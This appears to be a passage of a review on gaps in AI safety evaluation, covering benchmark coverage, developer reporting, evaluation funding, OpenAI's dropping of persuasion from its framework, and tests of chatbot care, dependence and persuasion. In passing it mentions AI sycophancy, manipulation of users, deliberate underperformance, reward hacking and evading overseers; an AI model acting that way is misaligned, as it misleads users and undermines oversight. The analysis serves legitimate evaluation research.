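The Code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Prandi and colleagues estimate that 88.2 per cent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but this figure is misleading because they treat hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The Code's list, as they reproduce it, does not mention emotional dependence or damaged relationships, and manipulation is the closest risk it includes.

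These six benchmarks have no questions about loss of control, but that doesn't show that nobody tests for it. Prandi and colleagues left out the dangerous-capability tests that developers run themselves and the confidential ones that outside evaluators run for them. They also left out the biology tests from SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing engineered pandemics, although their survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. They argue that the public can't use tests it can't see to hold companies to account. That is a fair complaint about public evidence, but a regulator who wants to know what companies have neglected has to count the private tests too.

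### What developers report about social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers tell the public. The version published at a machine-learning conference in 2026 covers 186 first-party reports, which developers issued about their own models at release, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 are entirely third-party, meaning outsiders did the testing.

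The researchers scored each report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it left out and 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias". It scored 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result.

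First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The difference held for all seven subjects after controlling for the provider, the provider's country and the year.

However, the comparison favors third-party studies. Reuel and colleagues found these studies by searching for each subject, so they included a paper on bias because it was about bias. If they had given it a 0 for each of the other six subjects, its average could not have exceeded 0.43. The third-party figure must therefore measure how thoroughly outsiders covered the subjects they chose, while a developer's average falls with every subject its report omits.

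Developers' reports also became less detailed over time. These are average scores for models released in five of the quarters that the researchers studied.

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Q3 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q3 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
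| Q2 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Q3 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The early quarters include so few models that one careful report can raise the average. Scores for bias and sensitive content rose again in the last quarter, which may mean the decline has ended, but 11 models may be too few to tell. The decline for environmental impact is clearer. Reporting has also declined within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias and harm for its earlier models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

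In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and non-profit developers about the reasons for these gaps. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies don't report on their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

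As further reasons, one interviewee cited the time it takes to design a new evaluation method, and another cited a shortage of researchers. Interviewees described sensitive content, the subject developers cover most consistently, as easier to define and measure than the others. It also threatens a company's reputation, and one interviewee said that firms concentrate on toxic output because their ordinary risk management already covers it.

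The ten interviews are direct evidence for the first step of the argument, that priorities influence what gets tested, though they can't show how common these motives are. The priorities were mostly commercial and political. Nobody quoted in the study dismissed the social subjects as unimportant. One interviewee called the working conditions of data labellers and moderators a matter "of the highest importance", yet only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned them.

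Even this count omits relational harm. The researchers took their categories from a longer scheme that also covers effects on people and society, such as trust and inequality, but they excluded those effects because they depend on how a model is deployed. Excluding them is sensible when comparing models before anyone has built a product with them, but it means a developer could score 3 on every subject without having examined how months of conversation affect a user.

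### Who runs the tests and who pays

Developers do most of their own safety testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, maps the evaluations cited in 75 system cards, in which developers report the tests they ran on a model at release. Of 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal and about 166 involved outsiders. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropies, companies and governments, and it is more concentrated than it would be if evaluators' funders had been drawn at random.

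Grill and *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* both point to a conflict of interest when companies test their own products. The funding study can't show whether this conflict changed any result, and it covers only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the outside testers of AI models are a small number of private evaluators, "often with focuses on particular risks", and a few government agencies. Its examples include METR, which measures how well models work autonomously, and Apollo Research, which tests them for deception. None of the private evaluators it names specialises in how prolonged chatbot use affects people.

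The terms of access also make some harms easier to test for than others. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), companies set the conditions for outside evaluators and often demand results very quickly. In a week, an evaluator can test whether a model gives correct instructions for making a toxin, but not whether people who talk to it every night see less of their friends. To study that, the evaluator would have to simulate users or use an earlier version of the model.

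According to a proposal in Tech Policy Press, philanthropic support for independent testing is unpredictable and insufficient, and the leading companies should pay into a common fund. This would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate, but whoever ran the fund would still have to decide which harms to fund testing for.

Evaluators and regulators react to test scores, as developers do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how evaluators retire old tests and how regulators follow results through leaderboards, technical reports and audits. If no test covers a harm, none of these groups has a result to react to.

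### What company researchers publish

Companies might study a harm in their research even if they leave it out of their release tests. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) checked this using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A company got credit for half a paper if half of the paper's authors worked there.

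The companies' safety research concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Only 4 per cent of all the companies' papers on generative AI, and 6 per cent of the universities', dealt with high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false statements by models. As shares of safety research alone, these figures would be much higher.

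Just 6 company papers and 16 university papers were about what Strauss and colleagues call behavioural risks. None of the 22 covered addiction or users forming relationships with AI systems.

This result came from a narrow search. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward-hacking" (when a model gets a high score without doing what its trainers wanted). Their list had no word for loneliness, attachment or companionship. They would have missed a paper on emotional reliance that used none of the listed terms, so the true number may be higher than zero. They also excluded system cards, and companies may do unpublished research.

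Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely but catastrophic dangers ahead of present ones. Both could play a part, but the figures on behavioural risks fit the commercial explanation badly. Companies and universities devoted nearly the same share of their papers to those risks, 0.39 and 0.45 per cent respectively. If companies avoided the subject to protect their products, one would expect universities to have studied it much more. Universities did devote a far larger share of their papers than companies did to medicine and misinformation.

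University researchers may have neglected behavioural risks for a different reason, a lack of data. Strauss and colleagues stress that companies hold the records of how people use their systems and seldom share them. An outsider can test a model's medical knowledge by asking it questions, but can't easily see how a user's conversations change over a year.

### When a test result requires a safeguard

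The largest developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) connects a test result to a safeguard in four steps:

1. OpenAI names a category of dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons.
2. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat.
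3. It tests powerful new models against the thresholds.
4. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. If a model reaches Critical, it needs safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI tracks three categories of danger: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the company doesn't generally say how sure it has to be that its safeguards work, so its commitments are loose even for the dangers it tracks.

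Suppose a test showed that one user in fifty had come to depend on the model for company. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for dependence, so it would not require the company to add a safeguard or delay the release. Staff could still act on the result, but they would have to persuade colleagues case by case, while staff responsible for biological risks could point to a written rule.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from late 2023, tracked four dangers and graded each from low to critical: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It also set up a second tier of "research categories" for dangers that might become severe but don't yet qualify for tracking. That tier includes models that underperform on purpose, but not persuasion.

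OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse. These measures target people who use a model to sway others. A model that sways its own user would come under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, but the Model Spec does not set a threshold that can delay a release.

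Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the original framework, partly because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it.

Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

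Emotional dependence would probably fail this rule. It is plausible, but it develops slowly, people can often recover from it, and they became dependent on television and gambling long before chatbots existed. It is also hard to measure, which would exclude it even if it met the other four conditions. Because the rule combines severity with ease of measurement, someone who sees only the final list of categories can't tell whether a harm was left out because it wasn't severe enough or because it was hard to measure.

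Regulators have since taken up a risk close to persuasion. Harmful manipulation is one of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, so a company that follows the Code has to assess it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices match the Code and a California transparency law. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

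Other laws are narrower. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess "the potential for catastrophic risks" and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. A company could apparently pass such an audit without ever testing for emotional dependence.

### Should the worst dangers come first?

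Developers have good reasons to put weapons and loss of control first. A single release that helped someone start a pandemic could kill millions of people, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo that, so testing for this danger is only useful before release. Developers can correct other faults later, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Testers are also scarce, and perhaps only a handful of organisations can judge whether a model would help a terrorist. Studying friendships would not take virologists away from that work, because a company would hire psychologists for it. Scarcity is therefore a weaker argument against studying friendships than it looks, although all evaluators compete for money, access to the model and time before the release date.

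Harms to individual users add up when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. A hypothetical disaster that would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. A hypothetical chatbot that seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of its 500 million users each year harms 5,000 people a year.

This example shows that a harm can be much smaller in each case and still be large in total. If the injuries were grave, 5,000 of them would also reach the number in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although no single event caused them. But the arithmetic is not enough to decide which risk deserves more testing. Some of the 5,000 people might recover completely, and nobody knows the chance of a disaster to within a factor of ten. A disaster large enough to prevent recovery would also do harm beyond the deaths it caused directly.

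Whether a harm is reversible also depends on whose perspective is considered. A company can restore the previous version of a model in a day, but that doesn't help a family whose child has died. So lawsuits over companion chatbots and self-harm, some of which Strauss and colleagues cite, are hard to dismiss as complaints about a fault that someone later fixed.

Yu and colleagues suggest a way to bring frequency into safety scores. Most benchmarks report how often a model refuses harmful requests of a given type, as if every type were equally common. They propose this adjustment:

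calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this type

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. It refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05 per cent of requests and sexual content for 5.93 per cent. By the formula, the model would give an unwanted answer about self-harm once in roughly 90,000 requests and an unwanted sexual answer once in about 110. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, but it does not follow from their own numbers.)

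Frequency alone would also be a poor guide, since one bad answer to a suicidal teenager can matter more than hundreds of explicit stories. Comparing these harms requires an estimate of severity too, which few benchmark builders provide. Relational harm builds up over many requests, so even its frequency is hard to estimate from a refusal rate, which only measures responses to single requests.

### Values, ease of scoring and severity compared

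The table sets out where each explanation predicts that gaps will appear, with the findings that support it and those that count against it.

| Explanation | Where it predicts gaps | Findings that fit | Findings that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer values | Harms that builders care little about, or whose discovery would hurt the company | Companies reported less about environmental costs they had once measured; one interviewee's company plays down bias for political reasons | Universities gave as small a share of their papers to behavioural risks as companies did |
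| Ease of scoring | Harms that are hard to define or that take a long time to appear | Most safety benchmarks use fixed prompts and pass-or-fail marks; developers report most consistently on sensitive content | Reporting on bias declined for years although BBQ offered a ready-made test |
| Severity | Harms that are mild or reversible in each case | OpenAI's framework and several outside evaluators concentrate on weapons, hacking and autonomous AI | Six public benchmarks had no questions about evading oversight; few benchmarks grade severity |

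Environmental reporting is the best evidence that developers' values influence which harms they assess, because measurement difficulty and severity explain it less well. Companies had already measured their models' energy use, and measuring it did not become harder after 2022. Low severity could explain why companies would never report energy use, but not why they started reporting it and then reported less. However, this evidence covers only what companies publish, and they may still measure environmental effects privately.

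Which harms public benchmarks cover depends more on how easy the harms are to score than on how severe they are. The people who build these benchmarks are often academics who need a test that anyone can run cheaply, such as a multiple-choice exam. Testing whether a model would evade its overseers requires a simulated workplace and people to review what the model did there. Companies can pay for such tests, and do so for the dangers they consider most serious. Severity may therefore explain which harms companies test for in private, though it explains little about which tests they and others publish.

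OpenAI had been grading the danger of persuasion for more than a year when it dropped the category in 2025, so the difficulty of measurement doesn't fully explain the decision. OpenAI's focus on severe harm would explain it. A wish to avoid rules that could delay a product people enjoy talking to would also explain it, but OpenAI's announcement gives no sign of that motive, and nobody has produced other evidence of it.

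Relational harm can't currently help distinguish between the three explanations, because all of them predict that few people will test for it. It appears slowly and is hard to score, each case is usually less severe than a death, and finding it could embarrass a company whose users come back every day. Sensitive content is a helpful comparison because developers report on it more consistently than any other subject, even though it is also a social harm and a single insulting reply seldom does lasting damage. Unlike relational harm, it is easy to recognise in one reply, and it embarrasses the company as soon as a user posts a screenshot.

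Companies' response to a cheap and reliable test for emotional dependence would distinguish between these explanations. If the difficulty of scoring was the obstacle, companies should adopt the test quickly. If they care mainly about the most severe harms, they might run it but would not let the result delay a release. If commercial motives matter most, they would publish the scores of models that did well and say little about the others.

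## Tests of social, emotional and care skills in AI systems

OpenAI already runs a test close to that one. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced it in October 2025, and OpenAI has published scores for "emotional reliance" since then. The scores reflect how often a model's replies break OpenAI's rules against encouraging dependence. Other researchers have built tests of social reasoning, empathy and companionship. Earlier counts missed most of this work because Wang and colleagues counted only tests of agents, while Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards and stopped in March 2025.

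Some tests measure whether a model can infer what a person believes or is facing. Others measure how it acts in a simulated social situation, supports someone in distress, maintains boundaries as a companion, or changes people's minds.

### Inferring what people leave unsaid

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues that gave theory of mind tests to both people and language models. Equal scores on these tests would not prove that people and models have equal ability. Sühr and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, which found that measures of sexism, racism and morality designed for people were not valid for language models, because the scores poorly predicted how the models behaved on other tasks.

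A model can also understand a person but fail to use that understanding. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, SimpleToM, in which models inferred a character's state of mind well but did not apply it when predicting what the character would do. Such a model might say that Anna doesn't know her train is cancelled, then predict that she will stay at home.

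HearsayBench tests for the same gap in advice. It contains 400 messages written by hand, each from a fictional person who needs help and faces a barrier they don't mention. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't go to her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban may tell her to apply for an emergency visa. The barriers come from reports by United Nations agencies and human rights groups on more than 80 regions. People who knew the regions checked 200 messages and correctly worked out the writer's situation in 94.5 per cent.

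An AI grader, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the replies of 15 models from 1 to 5 on six criteria: whether the model understood the situation, whether the person could follow the advice, whether the tone was right, whether the model admitted what it didn't know, how physically safe the advice was, and how socially safe it was. Advice was socially unsafe if it could lead the person's family, employer or community to punish them. This includes some relational harm, such as losing one's family, but the benchmark does not cover harm from attachment to the AI system itself.

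These are the scores of 5 of the 15 models. Higher is better, and in the last two columns it means safer.

| Model | Understanding | Usable advice | Tone | Physical safety | Social safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.48 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 | 4.21 | 3.08 | 2.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.99 | 2.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 3.07 |
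| LFM2-24B | 2.11 | 1.51 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 1.62 |

Social safety was the lowest of the six scores for 11 of the 15 models. GPT-6.1-Sol ranked first on understanding and tone but seventh on social safety. Every model scored higher on understanding people's situations than on giving advice about them, by 24 per cent on average. When a Pakistani child trapped in debt bondage at a brick kiln asked for help, advice from models included communicating clearly with his father and practising mindfulness.

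Iranmanesh and colleagues call the gap between how caring a reply sounds and how safe it is to follow "paper empathy". The gap was widest for the strongest models. Models that understood more still tended to give safer advice, with a correlation of about 0.96 between the published averages for understanding and safety across all 15 models. But tone improved much faster than safety, and safety hardly improved among the better models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on usable advice and 0.09 lower on average safety. A reader who judged these models by their tone would overestimate their safety, especially that of the best ones.

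### Simulated relationships

SOTOPIA (Zhou et al., 2024) is the best-known test of how AI systems act in social situations. Two characters with private goals talk to each other, for example to settle a price or a disagreement. Graders score whether each character reached its goal and how the conversation affected the relationship, so a system that wins an argument can still lose points for damaging the friendship.

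A sample of 300 of SOTOPIA's 3,860 tasks involved 46.3 per cent of the work activities in the government catalogue that Wang and colleagues used. A sample of the same size from SWE-bench, a leading test of fixing software bugs, involved 17.1 per cent. Social tests are scarce among agent benchmarks, but they can cover a wide range of work.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests companionship, which requires more than reaching a goal in one conversation. In the study, 28 AI systems talked to 500 simulated users for 20 turns each, once in Chinese and once in English. Each user has worries on three levels (surface, middle and core) and reveals a deeper one only if the system earns it.

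In one example, a woman says she is getting married next year and is terrified. Her underlying fear is that marriage will force her into a role other people have arranged for her. She withdraws if the reply calls her "sweetheart", tells her the feeling is normal and suggests talking to her fiancé. If the system recognises that marriage feels to her like giving up her own say, she explains what she is afraid of losing.

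AI graders score each system from 1 to 10 on ten skills, including recognising emotions, tolerating uncertainty without rushing to a solution, and disagreeing with the user at the right moment. A separate measure records how deeply the user confided in the system and whether the system had earned that trust.

In English, GPT-5.5 (8.27), Claude Opus 4.8 (8.24) and GPT-5.4 (8.21) were too close to rank. Three systems built for role-play came 24th, 26th and 28th. GPT-4o, whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew in 2025, came 27th. The most common failure was offering warmth, such as empty encouragement or forced cheerfulness, in place of real help. Systems did best on boundaries and safety, where the lowest score was 7.56. On tolerating uncertainty, scores ranged from 3.08 to 8.6.

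These results give mixed evidence on whether developers neglect social skill. General-purpose models did better than systems sold for their personality, so social skill may well improve as a by-product of general training. But even the best models were weak at challenging people and at helping them manage their emotions, and those skills are harder to learn from users who reward agreement.

*INTIMA* (2025), another companionship benchmark, classifies replies instead of grading skill. A reply reinforces companionship if it flatters the user or presents the chatbot as human-like or as better than human company. It maintains boundaries if it reminds the user that the chatbot is an AI, declines an unsuitable emotional role or points the user towards other people. All other replies are neutral.

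### Distress and dependence in system cards

AI companies themselves have created some of the most developed tests of how AI treats distressed people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports conversations in which a realistic simulated user raises mental illness, self-harm or emotional reliance, then responds to the model's replies and tries to draw out bad ones. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies.

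| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

These scores would be lower if OpenAI counted whole conversations instead of single messages. If a model complies in 96.1 per cent of its messages and each message is independent, about 55 per cent of 20-message conversations would contain at least one violation (1 − 0.961²⁰). At the June model's score of 0.989, about 20 per cent would. In practice violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make these shares smaller. OpenAI also chose difficult cases, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

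OpenAI treated the fall on self-harm as real and the other two as not statistically significant. It released the model anyway, because trials with actual users had shown no increase in bad replies on any of the three subjects. It said it would investigate why the simulations and the trials disagreed.

OpenAI published the decline on self-harm, and its *GPT-Live* also reports a fall in a voice model's emotional reliance scores, from 0.88 to 0.82. This counts against the simplest commercial explanation for gaps in testing, under which a company would publish only flattering results. The August release fits the severity explanation better, since OpenAI has no release threshold for these tests. But the reassuring trials with users could have justified the release under any explanation.

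OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among six tests for users under 18 and reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. It also describes tests in which no single message reveals that a user may harm themselves or someone else, so the model has to notice the risk from the whole conversation.

Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* (December 2025) covers similar subjects, describing the company's tests on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's system cards now include "user wellbeing" in standard safety testing. In July 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 across an area that includes wellbeing. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, it reported mixed results compared with Mythos 5.

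In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It addressed this largely by changing the system prompt, the instructions that its claude.ai app gives the model. The change protects people who use the app, but other companies' products that use the same model don't automatically include those instructions.

Most of these tests look for harm. In OpenAI's simulations, a message passes if it breaks no policy, so a dull but harmless reply to a grieving widow scores as well as one that comforts her. The companies therefore test for relational harm, at least in part, but these scores give little information about how good a model is at care. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception because it reports both sycophancy and "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.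 Sycophancy fell markedly, but wet-blanket replies rose slightly, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed.

### Persuasion, a social skill tested as a danger

Researchers have tested AI systems' ability to persuade people much more thoroughly than their ability to comfort them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

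In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers isolated the effect of persuasion by subtracting the change in ratings among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

AI shifted opinions more than every group of humans it was tested against. It beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers by 5.9. It also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though they chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a further round, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by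 4.1 points.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it gave more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

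In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. People also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers, although the researchers had instructed it to raise money. Feeling understood by an AI system is therefore weak evidence that it serves the user's interests.

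The effects faded over the following months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 from the first three experiments rated their opinions again. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

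This study shows that researchers can measure a social skill by its effect on real people, with a control group and a follow-up months later. CompanionBench used only simulated people and did not compare the AI systems with human companions or counsellors. This is partly because persuasion has an obvious outcome to measure, such as a change of opinion or the pence donated, while nobody agrees on the equivalent for care. It would also be unethical to assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might make them worse. Researchers can still study milder cases, and have done so. Liu and colleagues cite a long-term randomised study from 2025 by Fang and colleagues, in which people who used chatbots more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent.

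If developers test a social skill such as persuasion only as a threat, they learn when to restrict it but not how to use it well. Persuasion can also help people, as when a friend convinces a man with chest pains to go to hospital. Tests that reward low influence would favour a system that mentions the hospital once and drops the subject. To tell helpful persuasion from harmful persuasion, developers need to ask whose interests it served and whether the person is glad of it later. Measuring how much someone's agreement changed can't show either.

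### Harms that build up over weeks

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing single replies cannot catch the most important emotional harms. It defines affective safety as the class of risks that would not exist, or would be fundamentally different, if people had no emotions.

They distinguish self-alienation, unfairness and relational harm. In self-alienation, long contact with a system reshapes people's feelings until they reflect the system more than the people's own history. Unfairness occurs when a system regularly misreads the emotions of a social group, for example by attributing anger to Black people. Relational harm covers attachment to a system that has nothing at stake, loss of the patience that human relationships need, and harm to the user's friends and family.

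Their taxonomy also sorts harms by how long they take, whom they affect and what the system does. It covers chatbots, software that detects emotions, and feeds that provoke emotions. These are its entries for systems that people talk to.

| Who is harmed | In one exchange | Over many exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Confirming or amplifying the user's ideology | One-sided attachment; human relationships displaced or degraded |
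| Other people | Taking the user's side against someone absent | Weaker relationships between people |
| Society | Confirming or amplifying ideology on a large scale | Exploitation of emotional vulnerability |

Users can miss a slow harm, just as graders who read one reply at a time can. If a chatbot takes a woman's side after every quarrel with her husband, over several months she may become less willing to make up with him without noticing that anything is wrong, so asking her during that time might not reveal the harm. People who rate replies for training also see them one at a time and tend to prefer warmth and agreement, which teaches models to produce more of both.

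*Affective AI Safety* is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, and some of that evidence is weaker than it sounds. It cites an analysis of 391,000 messages (elsewhere it calls them conversations) in which more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The users in that analysis had all suffered some bad outcome, so the figure can't show how common sycophancy is with users in general.

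Ifländer and colleagues also claim that existing safety frameworks address affective harm "either narrowly or not at all". This is about right for public datasets. They cite a review of 144 open safety datasets, which found that the great majority dealt with dangerous, toxic, biased or private content. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions emotions only where software recognises them from biometric data, such as facial expressions.

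The claim is less accurate for laws on companion chatbots and for company testing. The paper itself notes that Chinese rules from 2026 require emotional boundaries and measures against overdependence, and that California and New York have laws on companion chatbots. It does not discuss the emotional reliance scores that OpenAI had been publishing since 2025. OpenAI's simulated conversations can also reveal problems that appear only after many messages.

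Its argument holds better for the longest timescales, because a long simulated conversation is still one conversation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, but the safeguard concerns self-harm and violence. Single replies can't show that a user has become dependent, but they can reveal some of the causes. For example, a grader can flag a chatbot's claim that it understands a user better than her friends do, even in a first conversation.

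### Who decides what a caring answer is

Liu and colleagues relied on experts to decide what counts as a good answer, as some builders of emotional intelligence tests for people do, and took their ten skills from 25 theories in psychology and counselling. OpenAI judges answers in its tests by its own policies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that clinicians helped the company teach the model to recognise distress and calm a conversation, but the company still decides what counts as a violation.

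HearsayBench criticises models for relying on Western therapeutic ideas such as setting boundaries and communicating openly. These ideas are sensible in the West but can fail elsewhere. For example, a woman whom tribal elders have falsely accused of adultery may face violence if she speaks up. However, HearsayBench exists only in English, and people from the regions it covers have checked only half of its messages.

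CompanionBench's rankings were almost the same in Chinese and English, with a correlation of 0.951. This could mean that the skills carry over between cultures, or that the rankings matched because both versions relied on the same theories and graders.

The graders are a source of error too. Liu and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models from their own company by about 0.2 to 0.3 points, more than the 0.06 points that separated the top three systems in English. Excluding each company's judge when scoring that company's models addresses this favouritism, but it can skew the comparison if some judges are stricter than others. Suppose two systems both deserve an 8, and one judge tends to score half a point too high, another correctly, and a third half a point too low. The system scored without the lenient judge averages 7.75, while the one scored without the strict judge averages 8.25.

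To avoid this, they kept every judge and estimated how strict each one was with a Rasch model, which psychologists use for human examiners:

score = θ + β + ε

Here θ is the quality of the system, β is the judge's general tendency to score high or low, and ε is noise. Because every judge scores every system, the model can estimate β and remove it. This corrects for strictness and reduces favouritism, but it can't correct a mistake that all the judges share, such as being impressed by fluent sympathy.

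Gemini 3.5 Flash was both the main grader in HearsayBench and one of the 15 models tested. Its scores placed it fourth overall, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic and another from Google, so any favouritism was not enough to put it first. Its chance-corrected agreement with people from the regions was 0.81 on the replies that both scored.

Liu and colleagues trained a simulated user on real conversations, and it learned to write much more like a real user. However, people confided deeply after a good AI reply in only 2.28 per cent of the real turns, so the researchers added artificial examples in which empathy earns trust and lecturing loses it. They then scored AI systems by how far the simulated user opened up. They showed that it reacts to a system's behaviour as they intended, but OpenAI's conflicting results on self-harm are a reason to doubt that simulations can establish whether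 real people react the same way.

Twenty turns are also too few to form a friendship. No system came close to the deepest level of trust, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to testing only a single session. In Tronto's terms, they test attentiveness, because the user's need is hidden, and, to some extent, responsiveness, because the user reacts to each reply. But the conversation ends before anyone can see whether the woman who feared her wedding talked to her fiancé, or whether she was glad she did.

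### Can measured care become manipulation?

A test of care can make a system more manipulative if developers train on it. A chatbot rewarded whenever a user confides something private may learn to be trustworthy, or it may learn to extract secrets. Liu and colleagues propose using some of their measures as a training signal, including ones based on how much the user opens up. They distinguish earned trust from unearned disclosure, but they rely on an AI grader's judgment of each reply to do so.

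Behaviour that earns a chatbot a good score can also make users attached to it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, points out that people feel understood and become more attached when a chatbot gives attentive, tailored replies, remembers personal details and has a stable personality. CompanionBench rewards several of these qualities, including picking up earlier themes and keeping a consistent tone. It also penalises flattery and overpromising, so a system can't score well through warmth alone.

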